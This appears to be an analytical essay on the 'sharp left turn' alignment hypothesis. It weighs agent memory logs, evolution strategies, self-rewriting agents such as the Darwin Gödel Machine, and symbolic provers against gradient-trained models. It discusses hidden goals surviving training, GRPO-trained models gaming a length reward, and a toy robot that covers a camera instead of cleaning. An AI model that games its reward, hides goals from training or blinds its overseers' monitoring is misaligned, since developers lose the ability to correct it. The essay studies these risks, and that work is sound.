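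Fox and colleagues also tested their log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. The score estimates the chance that a human player who had got equally far would win. Each agent played five games in a row and could consult the log of its earlier games. With the log, the average best score rose from 13.5% to 24.5% for GPT-5.6 and from 5.1% to 11.3% for Kimi K3. Kimi with the log still did worse than GPT-5.6 without it, but the two models ran in different agent software, so the comparison isn't exact.

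Stronger models don't always benefit more. On ARC-AGI-3, the same log added between 15.7 and 21.0 points to the scores of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and the much stronger Fable 5. Some developers also find that less scaffolding is better. ARC Prize reports that a winning team in its 2026 contest credited its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and that hand-crafted tools had hurt performance.

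These results qualify Soares's expectation that many gains will come from somewhere other than training. Such gains already exist and can be large, but their size depends heavily on what the model learned through gradient training. Developers therefore get some warning, because they can test each newly trained model with memory and tools before release, but a better harness can appear months later. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public games show how much an early test could miss.

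### Can context do what weight changes do?

In the 2023 comments on Pope's post, the reader who had brought up AlphaZero thought that language models lacked a way to keep improving on their own. Another reader replied that retrieval (looking up stored text) combined with step-by-step reasoning had already mostly solved this.

The commenter replied that the reader was describing a way to use a model, not a way for it to learn. He said that a person is "permanently smarter" after a week of work on a research project, which in a neural network would correspond to a change in the weights. He suspected that learning through weights can do things that learning through context can't. For comparison, he said that nothing you could show a person would give them a deep understanding of chemistry from scratch in ten minutes, and he thought that many copies of the person working together wouldn't help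 either.

The comparison is strongest for a model with no tools or external memory. A chemistry textbook in the input gives the model facts to consult, but a chemist also has thousands of hours of practice that shape which ideas come to mind. A model that lacks that judgment may not know which page to look up.

But the ten-minute limit doesn't apply to an agent that can work for weeks and save its results. It also doesn't need to fit everything it has learned into its input at once. Fox and colleagues' logs grew as long as 320,000 lines. When they cut how much recent material GPT-5.5 could hold from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent without a log did worse, but the agent with one did not.

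The game simulators also show that an agent can store a skill outside its context and weights, in a program. Once an agent has written a program that finds a route through a maze, it can run the program and doesn't need good intuitions about that maze. ARC Prize saw Astra build a small collection of such programs in a game with guards and patrols. Astra began with a route-finding program, added combat rules, then modelled the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

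This is good evidence against a strict limit in small worlds with fixed rules. It is much weaker evidence against such a limit in chemistry, where nobody can write down all the rules after a few hours of experimenting. ARC Prize cautions that its games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Another commenter on Pope's post thought the difference between context and weights might not matter much, because developers can usually take what a model works out during use and train it into the weights without much difficulty. He thought this might not work for learning how to learn. His argument bears on the sharp left turn because this training uses gradient descent. If an AI's discoveries had to be trained into its weights before they made it much more capable, developers would keep the control that gradient updates give them.

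### Do the gains from memory keep growing?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that performance typically flattens as thinking time increases. Astra's results in the Standard harness fit this pattern. Going from medium to high effort added 16.2 points, the next level added 4.5, and maximum effort added 3.4.

Memory might behave differently, since an agent can use what it learned yesterday to learn more today. The NetHack experiment offers some support for this. The log gave only a modest advantage in the first game, when there was no earlier experience to consult. For GPT-5.6, the advantage had grown to 11 points by the fifth game, and Fox and colleagues found that the model improved steadily. Kimi played poorly in the early games, and its best score in any series jumped from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games.

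The rising curves show the best score so far, which can't go down, so even an agent that learned nothing would seem to improve. The best of five die rolls, for example, averages about 5.4, compared with 3.5 for a single roll. The agents without the log also had five chances, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence of learning than the rise itself. Each series also used a fixed seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowledge of that dungeon, which wouldn't help in another.

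The gains had not levelled off after five games, but that is too few to tell whether they would continue for fifty. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle this either, because Astra's score has almost no room left to rise, and Fox and colleagues started each game with an empty workspace, so no knowledge passed from one game to the next.

A complete log removes one reason for knowledge to level off. In the simple model of culture, knowledge stopped growing when the group forgot things faster than its existing knowledge helped it discover new ones. An agent with a log forgets nothing, but it also keeps its mistakes. In a game with fixed rules, a mistaken belief soon leads to a wrong prediction, and the agent can correct it. During months of open-ended research, an agent could build on a false conclusion for a long time before anything contradicted it. Karten says the next step for his self-rewriting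 agent is stronger checking of evidence, which is close to the selection of ideas that Byrnes considers necessary for open-ended discovery.

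## Can evolutionary search do the work of gradient descent?

An agent that learns from notes and tools keeps the weights it got from gradient descent, but evolutionary search can change them. It tries variations on a system, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Developers also apply it to the prompts and code around a fixed network. AI systems that do AI research propose and test changes to the training process itself in a similar cycle.

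### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

An evolution strategy (ES) improves a network's weights without backpropagation. It makes several copies of the network, adds a small random change to every weight in each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights by an average of the random changes, giving more weight to changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the basic estimate as

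gradient estimate = 1 / (N × σ) × Σ (score of copy × random change)

where N is the number of copies and σ sets the size of the changes. Each random change comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the strategy multiplies it by σ before adding it to the weights.

Suppose the taxi model has a weight of 1 and should predict a fare of 6 euros for 2 kilometres. Its score is minus the squared error, so higher is better. With σ = 0.1 and random changes of +1 and −1, the two copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9. They score −14.44 and −17.64, so the estimate is

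1 / (2 × 0.1) × (−14.44 × 1 + −17.64 × −1) = 3.2 / 0.2 = 16

The true gradient of the loss is −16, so the score rises at a rate of 16, exactly as estimated. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, as it does under gradient descent.

The match is exact because the score is quadratic. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, prove that the method recovers the true gradient of any quadratic score on average, however large the changes are. For other scores, it estimates the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of all the copies that random changes could produce:

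smoothed score(w) = average of score(w + σ × random change)

Changing w shifts the whole distribution of possible copies. The bell curve determines how many more of them score well, so nobody needs to know the slope of the score itself.

This makes ES useful when the score's gradient is zero. Suppose a checker awards 1 point if w is at least 3 and 0 points otherwise. At w = 2.9, the score is 0 and stays 0 after a tiny increase in w, so the gradient is zero. But with σ = 0.1, about 16% of the random copies reach 3, and at w = 2.95 about 31% would. The smoothed score therefore rises with w, so ES can follow it.

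The disadvantage is that each copy returns only one number, however many weights it has. Kaya and Hashemi calculate the resulting error for a score that changes linearly with the weights. If the strategy tests N random changes together with their opposites, then

expected squared error = (number of weights + 1) / N × squared length of the gradient

With a million weights and 30 such pairs, the squared error is about 33,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Making the two equal would take about a million pairs. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

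### How can 30 copies be enough?

Researchers had assumed that evolution strategies would not work on large language models. Earlier experiments used 10,000 or more copies of networks with at most a few million weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) used only 30 copies and improved models with up to 8 billion weights.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain how this is possible by splitting each update into a useful part, which points along the gradient, and noise at right angles to it. In their simplified model, averaging over more copies leaves the useful part unchanged and shrinks the noise:

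noise / useful part = √((number of weights − 1) / N)

With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the noise is still about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the same point geometrically by noting that in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random change is nearly at right angles to the direction that would help.

An update like this can still improve the model if most directions barely affect the score. The noise then moves the weights a long way without doing much, while the useful parts of successive updates add up. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested this account on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. If the noise is a random walk, the total distance the weights travel should be

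learning rate × √(number of weights × number of updates / N)

With their learning rate of 0.00075 and 30 copies, this gives about 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was a random walk, even though the model had become much better at its tasks.

Dailey and colleagues found that the original model kept improving even though all 30 copies did worse than it for much of the training. This happened with two 7-billion-weight language models on puzzles and with a small image classifier. Suppose the original scores 90, one copy scores 82 and another 78. Both copies were changed too much, but the first change did less damage, so a much smaller step towards the first copy and away from the second can still improve the original.

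Smaller changes produced more copies that beat the original, but training made less progress because the differences between copies were too small to distinguish from noise. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging them all. So ES has little in common with natural selection beyond the name, since no copy has to beat the original and none survives to the next round. It keeps one set of weights throughout and moves it roughly in the direction that improves performance, as gradient descent does.

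### ES against reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of gradient-based reinforcement learning that makes a model's above-average answers to each problem more likely. In Countdown, a popular test, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

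Qiu and colleagues reported that ES raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 36.4 points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setup, even though they tuned GRPO separately for each model and used the same ES settings throughout. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small models, using Countdown and three mathematics tests, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons.

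| Work | Model | ES on Countdown | GRPO on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.6% | 74.5% |

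The two groups trained the same Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and got 14.8% and 56.4%. That gap is much larger than the gap between ES and GRPO in either experiment, so ES's early win may be due more to how well the researchers ran GRPO than to the methods. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in implementation, settings or evaluation as possible reasons for the discrepancy.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO using the same amount of computation. GRPO improved the model's first answer more, while ES did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. After GRPO training on school mathematics, the model did worse than before training with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO appears to concentrate on solutions the model already finds easily, which makes rarer correct solutions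 harder to reach.

ES also now takes much less computation to run. Changing every number in a 4,096 × 4,096 block of weights separately takes almost 17 million random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues instead multiply two random lists of 4,096 numbers each, which takes only 8,192. They report that this kind of shortcut trains billion-weight models about a hundred times faster when there are many copies. They used it to raise a 14-billion-weight model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 processors, where GRPO wouldn't fit in the available memory.

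Earlier versions of ES tested each random change along with its opposite. Kaya and Hashemi instead compare each copy with the average of the others, so every test explores a new direction. On another 14-billion-weight model, this allowed about 523 updates in the roughly 29 hours that the older version needed for 200, and accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. They compared only versions of ES, so the result doesn't show that ES beats reinforcement learning.

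All these models had already learned language through gradient descent. Without pretraining, ES needs far more computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with ES, using more than a million copies per update. It predicted text slightly better than a transformer of similar dimensions trained with plain SGD on the same amount of data per step, but it took about 180 times as many processor-hours. The two networks also had different designs. ES can therefore replace gradient descent in the last stage of training, at least for pretrained models of the sizes tested, but nobody has shown that it can replace the stage that produces most of a language model's general knowledge with a practical amount of computation.

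Replacing gradient descent with ES would also change little about developers' control, because they would still run the updates. A gain from ES literally comes from outside SGD, but Soares worries about a different kind of gain, in which a system learns faster than its developers can correct it.

### Searching over prompts and code

A second kind of search changes the text or software that a model uses, without changing the model's weights. Random edits would be almost useless, because changing a few characters in a program usually breaks it, so a language model proposes the edits. It reads earlier versions and their results, then writes a new version. The result of an automatic test determines whether the new version is kept.

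AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for algorithms this way. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs. Gemini models suggest changes, and the system stores promising programs in a database and uses some as examples in later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it made an operation used in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

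The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, applies the method to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to a hypothetical machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The real system instead tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps an archive of working versions, including some that scored poorly, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

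GEPA, from July 2025, searches over prompts. A model reads the record of an attempt, explains in writing what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, so it can combine lessons from prompts with different strengths. The first version of the paper reports that GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average over four tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. One reason is that a written explanation of a failure contains much more information than a score.

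Unlike ES, these methods select the best candidates and build on them. They produce some of the gains Soares expected to come from outside gradient descent, since the weights stay fixed during the search. But the gains depend on a gradient-trained model to suggest sensible changes and a reliable test for improvement. AlphaEvolve can time a program or count multiplications automatically. A search for a better business strategy or a safer AI would have no such test, and it could select whatever scored best on a poor substitute.

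### AI systems that do AI research

Pope describes two routes to a fast takeoff: AI systems that do AI research and AI systems that seek out their own training data. He expects AI research to speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to it than people do. An AI that gathers its own training data might get better at bioengineering by running and analysing experiments much faster than human scientists do. Pope doesn't expect either route to release capability gains as suddenly as human culture did, and he thinks developers could study both in existing systems first.

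Most results of AI research, such as better data or a better network design, help only once someone trains a model with them. The faster operation that AlphaEvolve found sped up Gemini's training but didn't make any existing Gemini model smarter. Some results, such as a better prompt or a new tool, can help an existing model at once.

The need for training also limits the speed of the cycle. Suppose researchers take three months to develop ideas for a new model and three months to train it. If AI does the research ten times faster, a cycle takes 3.3 months instead of six, so progress is less than twice as fast. Progress would be faster if AI also shortened training, or if small experiments provided most of the information a large training run would.

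Even the research itself may not speed up much when AI takes over a large share of it. Suppose AI systems instantly do work that used to take a quarter of researchers' time. The other three quarters still takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.33 times as fast. If the share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast.

Whether the feedback can sustain itself is a separate matter. Suppose AI systems become 10% better at research and use this to make the next generation 8% better, which makes the one after that 6.4% better. Each gain is 0.8 times the last, so the gains fade and add up to about 50%. If each gain were 1.2 times the last, they would grow until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped them. This ratio rises as the researchers get better and falls as the easiest discoveries run out. We couldn't tell which effect is stronger from the share of the research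 that AI does.

### What does gradient descent gain from seeing inside?

The success of ES bears on an argument for optimism about alignment. In *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, the forum writer Noosphere89 calls AIs "white boxes" because developers can read and change everything inside them, which they can't do with a human brain. He later withdrew his endorsement of that version of the post, but other optimists make the same argument. The post quotes the researcher Nora Belrose, who says developers don't need to work out by hand which weights to change, since SGD can search for the changes that most improve alignment. She adds, "I'd be much more worried if we didn't have SGD".

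Byrnes objected to the term "white box". In his view, a neural network is a black box with a button on the front labelled "SGD". Pressing the button changes what is inside, but it doesn't let anyone explain why the network gave a particular answer. Belrose was using the term in its computer security sense, where a white box is a program whose code can be inspected. So both can be right about neural networks, and the argument concerns control rather than understanding.

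Noosphere89 also lists reasons why a hidden goal would be unlikely to survive gradient training. Gradient descent calculates how every weight affects the loss, so no part that influences the output is shielded from change. It treats each update separately, so the prospect of better performance later can't protect a hidden goal now. It also uses only the immediate slope, so a mechanism that made the network fail if certain weights changed together wouldn't stop it from changing them.

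In the discussion of the post, he conceded that effective evolution strategies (ES) would weaken his whole case. He expected evolutionary methods to be too limited because they can't use information about the network's internals. This expectation was too strong for fine-tuning language models, where ES reaches similar accuracy to gradient-based reinforcement learning on several tasks, even with only 30 copies of the model. But the large amount of compute needed to pretrain with ES supports his view, as does the way ES changes the weights.

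If a weight has no effect on the score, its gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves it roughly unchanged, while ES moves it at random. Hoy and colleagues found that about 88% of the weights barely changed under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES. Over four tasks in a row, ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar decline in a smaller model, which kept losing common-sense ability long after it had stopped improving at Countdown.

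This is a disadvantage for control, because selecting by score doesn't protect qualities the score doesn't measure. But it may be smaller than the distances suggest. Ba and colleagues found that a small share of the larger weight changes produced almost all of the improvement, and that other abilities mostly survived if the settings were suitable. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting to small training sets. Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used just 200 examples per task. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, ES also improved instruction following by 2.2 points, while GRPO reduced it by 1.3 points.

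There is some evidence that ES is less likely to exploit a faulty score. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with ES didn't, even though ES had no such penalty. The researchers suggest that this is because ES rewards a neighbourhood of similar models, and a trick that works for one set of weights may fail for its neighbours. They tested only one simple task with four runs per setting, so the result is only a hint that access to a model's internals isn't always an advantage.

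The concession may also have been broader than necessary. Pope's co-author replied under *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose* that their arguments don't require language models, as long as developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimization. The co-author doesn't say that every capability gain has to come from white-box optimization too. Developers could improve a network with ES and then align it with gradient descent, because both methods change the same weights. Ba and colleagues combined ES with GRPO in both orders to improve reasoning, which shows that the two can work on the same model, but they didn't test alignment.

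Searches over prompts and code are harder to fit into this argument. If an agent has rewritten its own tools, gradient updates to the model don't undo the change. Developers can read the new code, so it is a white box in Belrose's sense, but they can't calculate a gradient that shows which line to change to make the agent more honest.

A commenter under Noosphere89's post imagined a more powerful search in which a system repeatedly finds the best learning algorithm it can and applies it to its whole process, including the search for better algorithms. The commenter thought this might release a reserve as large as the one Pope sees in human evolution, but didn't know whether such a method exists. AlphaEvolve and AI research agents already do a small part of this when they improve the training of later models. Developers keep the access that the optimists count on as long as the algorithms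 these systems find still rely on gradients, but they could lose it if a search found a much better algorithm that didn't use them.

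## Could symbolic methods drive progress, and would that defeat the hypothesis?

Symbolic methods are the most familiar AI algorithms that don't need gradients. A person can in principle read a symbolic program, identify its goals and correct them. Someone who expects these methods to drive AI progress could argue that the sharp left turn will never happen, because the decisive gains will come from programs with readable goals instead of networks with hidden ones.

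This objection covers very different systems, only some of which depend on gradient descent. A geometry prover made entirely of hand-written rules has no weights, so gradient descent plays no role in it. In a hybrid, often called neurosymbolic, a network trained by gradient descent proposes steps and a symbolic program checks them or works out what follows. A model trained by gradient descent can also write a symbolic program, such as a simulator for a game, and then run it.

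### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

AlphaGeometry, a hybrid from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in plane geometry. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop in which a symbolic engine and a language model take turns:

1. A person translates the problem into a formal language for geometry.
2. The engine applies its rules to the given facts until it reaches the conclusion or finds nothing new.
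3. If the engine is stuck, the network reads the problem and suggests a point to add to the diagram.
4. The engine tries again with the extra point, and the loop continues until it finds a proof or reaches a limit.

For example, a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The engine fails to prove this from the three corners alone. The network adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

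The network's suggestions don't have to be right, because the engine derives every step. A useless point wastes time, but it can't lead to a proof of a false theorem unless the engine makes a mistake. A later team found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published olympiad proofs, where one step relied on an unproved assumption that three points lay on one line.

Gradient descent taught the network which points to suggest. People wrote the rules of deduction, and the engine produced the training examples. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts its proof needed. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, that point became an example of a helpful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used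 added points.

### A prover without a network

In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a symbolic prover that outperforms AlphaGeometry without a neural network. AlphaGeometry's results had looked like good evidence that a symbolic prover needs one. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its symbolic engine solved 14 by itself, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the trained network.

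Their prover, HAGeo, calculates coordinates for the whole diagram and searches for coincidences, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle. Such a point is likely to help because it connects facts the engine has not yet connected. HAGeo picks candidates at random, adds points over six rounds and then runs the engine. If that fails, it tries again with other points.

| System | How it chooses new points | Problems solved out of 30 |
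|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | It adds none | 14 |
| The same engine with human-written rules | Fixed rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | A trained network | 25, or 24 in the recount by Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | At random | 25 |
| HAGeo | Coincidences in the diagram, with some random points | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 30 |

Random points did about as well as the trained network, even though Duan and colleagues used fewer attempts than AlphaGeometry did. So the original result shows that the network beat one particular set of human-written rules, but not that the network was necessary.

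Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that were harder on average. HAGeo solved 64% of them with roughly as many engine runs as AlphaGeometry, which solved 43%. With four times as many attempts, HAGeo reached 70%. But it solved only two of the 22 hardest problems, and AlphaGeometry solved none.

The newer hybrid, AlphaGeometry2, is stronger than both. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, 2025) reports that it solves 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from the last 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. The developers improved the network, the search, the engine and the formal language together, so the network alone doesn't account for the gain. The improved formal language raised the share of problems the system can express from 66% to 88%. It can't solve the other 12%, however well it reasons, because it can't express them.

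*AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, credits both AlphaGeometry2 and HAGeo with gold-medal performance. HAGeo, which is purely symbolic, therefore competes with good hybrids, but only in plane geometry. It can't take problems in English as input. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate problems into HAGeo's language, fewer than 20% of the translations passed a numerical check without manual work. GPT-6 Astra, a gradient-trained model, holds the record on ARC-AGI-3, which tests a much wider range of skills.

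### Proofs in Lean

Most mathematics has no compact set of rules like those for plane geometry. Mathematicians can instead write statements and proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. They usually build a proof from tactics, small programs that each carry out one step. To prove "Q and P" from "P and Q", for example, one tactic splits the goal into two, and others prove each part from what is given. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

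*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which uses a network of 3 billion weights to suggest tactics and estimate how hard the rest of the proof will be. A search procedure explores the most promising suggestions, and Lean executes or rejects each tactic. Nonsensical suggestions from the network don't harm the proof, much as useless points suggested by AlphaGeometry's network don't.

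AlphaProof relies more on gradient descent. Its network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from 300,000 steps in human proofs. Another model translated about a million informal problems into 80 million formal ones, which AlphaProof then practised on, using Lean to check which attempts had worked. Each tactic reduced its reward by one point, so it learned to favour short proofs.

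Hubert and colleagues compared versions of the network from different stages of this practice. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem, which earlier versions couldn't match even with far more search. All versions worked under the same Lean rules. This is much better evidence that training matters than the 30 geometry problems are.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while in use. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and practises on them with more gradient updates. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it scored 43.7% after 12 processor-hours of search per problem and 58.3% after 500 processor-days of this extra training. At the 2024 IMO, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two or three days of training. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and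 their combined score was one point short of gold.

AlphaProof therefore fits poorly with the idea that symbolic methods will replace gradient descent. Lean makes gradient training more effective because it can score millions of attempts without human help. If proof checkers spread to more fields, developers may run more gradient updates.

### Programs that a trained model writes

Program synthesis is the search for a program that fits a set of examples. The early ARC-AGI puzzles were a natural test for it, because the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In its review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) highlighted "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, receives feedback and revises it.

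By 2026, ARC Prize had found a general model doing something similar without being told to. GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand as it played ARC-AGI-3. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism and the second is its new length. In other notes, it recorded the rules of a game or the positions of its controls. ARC Prize describes this as algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language, and had seen less precise versions in other models.

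Astra did much of its reasoning in symbolic form, using this shorthand and, when it could run code, small programs it wrote. But gradient descent trained the model that invented the notation and decided which programs to write. If we measured contributions by counting the steps ordinary code carried out, we would credit the symbolic part with nearly all of the work, even though the model wrote that code.

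### Marcus, Chollet and the bitter lesson

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, argues that symbolic parts already deserve much of the credit for progress in AI. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. He found a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where explicit if-then rules determine what the program does next. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computation.

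In a post that May, Marcus (2026) put the total at 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. Later that month, he said the spread of such tools vindicated what he had argued for 30 years. Belle and Marcus (2026) argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling alone won't produce reliable reasoning and that neuro-symbolic hybrids are the most promising route.

Marcus is right that the software around a model can matter a lot, as the ARC-AGI-3 results with different harnesses show. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much each part contributes. Claude Code couldn't write software for a user without its language model, while the model could still write code in an ordinary chat. Marcus also counts any call to a program as a use of symbolic AI. By that standard, a model that uses a calculator is neurosymbolic, so his claim is weaker than it sounds. A hybrid system also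 still depends on gradient descent to train its neural network.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, wants to replace more of the current method. His company Ndea is working on what he calls symbolic descent. The aim is to find the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview he gave in March 2026. That April, Ndea quoted a description of the project as "An alternative to Deep Learning itself".

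The principle behind this is called minimum description length:

total length = length of the program + length of the data it leaves unexplained

Suppose a table lists the distance and fare of 1,000 taxi rides, and each fare is exactly three times the distance. The program "fare = 3 × distance" can then replace the column of fares. It will probably work for the next ride too, because a rule that short is unlikely to fit all that data by accident. Gradient descent can't search for such programs directly. It relies on small changes, such as moving a weight from 3 to 2.99, and there is nothing between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so it has no gradient to follow.

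Summify reports that Chollet gives the project a 10% to 15% chance of success and expects AGI around 2030. He thinks AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines that works on a large store of knowledge, an idea that also appears in Y Combinator's chapter list for the interview. These odds make symbolic descent a reasonable research bet but a weak basis for predicting where progress will come from. Ndea may also keep some gradient training. *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, published by The Decoder, reports that the company planned at its launch to let deep learning guide the search for programs. In 2025, The Decoder reported that Chollet wanted to combine deep learning for pattern recognition with symbolic reasoning for structured problems.

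Critics doubt that adding symbolic parts will help for long. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his "bitter lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. He told *Nature*, in an article republished by Scientific American, that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers neurosymbolic approaches incompatible with the way networks learn, according to the same article.

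Sutton's argument is stronger against hand-written rules than against Chollet's plan to have computers discover the rules. AlphaProof is also a problem for LeCun's argument, since its network learned from a symbolic checker on a huge scale. Judging by today's best systems, symbolic tools will do more of the reasoning while trained networks control how those tools are used. That would leave the sharp left turn's usual setting, a powerful gradient-trained model, largely unchanged.

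### One planner, two goals

Chollet's bet could still pay off, so it is worth asking what would happen to the hypothesis if gradient training disappeared altogether. Soares argues that good reasoning is an attractor but that the goal remains free. A toy cleaning robot can illustrate the free goal without any learning. A programmer gives it a planner with three steps:

1. Work out which situation each available action would lead to.
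2. Check every new situation against the goal, and stop if one passes.
3. If none passes, repeat the process from each of the new situations.

The planner checks all plans with one action before any plan with two, so it always finds one of the shortest.

The robot is in a room with some heaps of dirt and a camera. It can sweep up one heap at a time. If there is a cloth, the robot can also fetch it and then cover the camera. Goal A is "there are no heaps on the floor", and goal B is "the camera sees no heaps".

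With three heaps and a cloth, the first action leaves either two heaps on the floor or the cloth in the robot's hand, and neither meets either goal. After two actions, the robot could have one heap left, two heaps left and the cloth in its hand, or three heaps left and a covered camera. The covered camera meets goal B, so the planner stops there. For goal A, it continues to a third action and finds that three sweeps will clean the floor.

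| Situation | Plan for goal A | Plan for goal B |
|---|---|---|
| One heap, with a cloth | Sweep | Sweep |
| Three heaps, no cloth | Sweep three times | Sweep three times |
| Three heaps, with a cloth | Sweep three times | Fetch the cloth, cover the camera |

The planner is equally competent in both columns, and only the line of code that states the goal differs. A test with one heap can't distinguish the goals, and neither can a test with three heaps if the planner's model of the room leaves out the cloth. Once someone adds the cloth to that model, the robot with goal B becomes more capable and stops cleaning. Its goal hasn't changed, and it was never trained.

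AlphaProof is a larger example of the same freedom, although it does use gradient training. During practice, it tried either to prove or to disprove each statement, chosen at random. It used the same network and search for both, and the Lean checker accepted valid proofs and disproofs alike. At the 2024 IMO, the ability to disprove statements helped AlphaProof reject most of the hundreds of candidate answers that another model proposed.

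### What an explicit goal would change

The robot example also supports part of the symbolic objection. A programmer who reads "the camera sees no heaps" can notice the mistake and correct it before the robot finds a cloth. If the same goal were spread across a network's weights, tests with one heap would not reveal the mistake. Soares's assumption that developers have only limited feedback or rules to shape an AI's aims is much weaker for a system with a single, readable goal.

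But the programmer still has to write the right goal. Goal A is better than goal B, but a robot pursuing it might sweep all the dirt into the next room if it could open doors. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* points out that formal proofs and chess have perfect external judges, but moral philosophy, law and running a business don't. MIRI tried to write such a goal explicitly, as a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown, and failed. Readable code would have made a flaw in the formula easier to find, but it wouldn't have supplied a correct formula.

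It is less clear whether Soares's claim about an attractor applies to symbolic reasoning. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky says he would expect capabilities to outrun alignment under outer optimization loops such as "natural selection" and "gradient descent". A hand-written planner has no outer loop, so this part of the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

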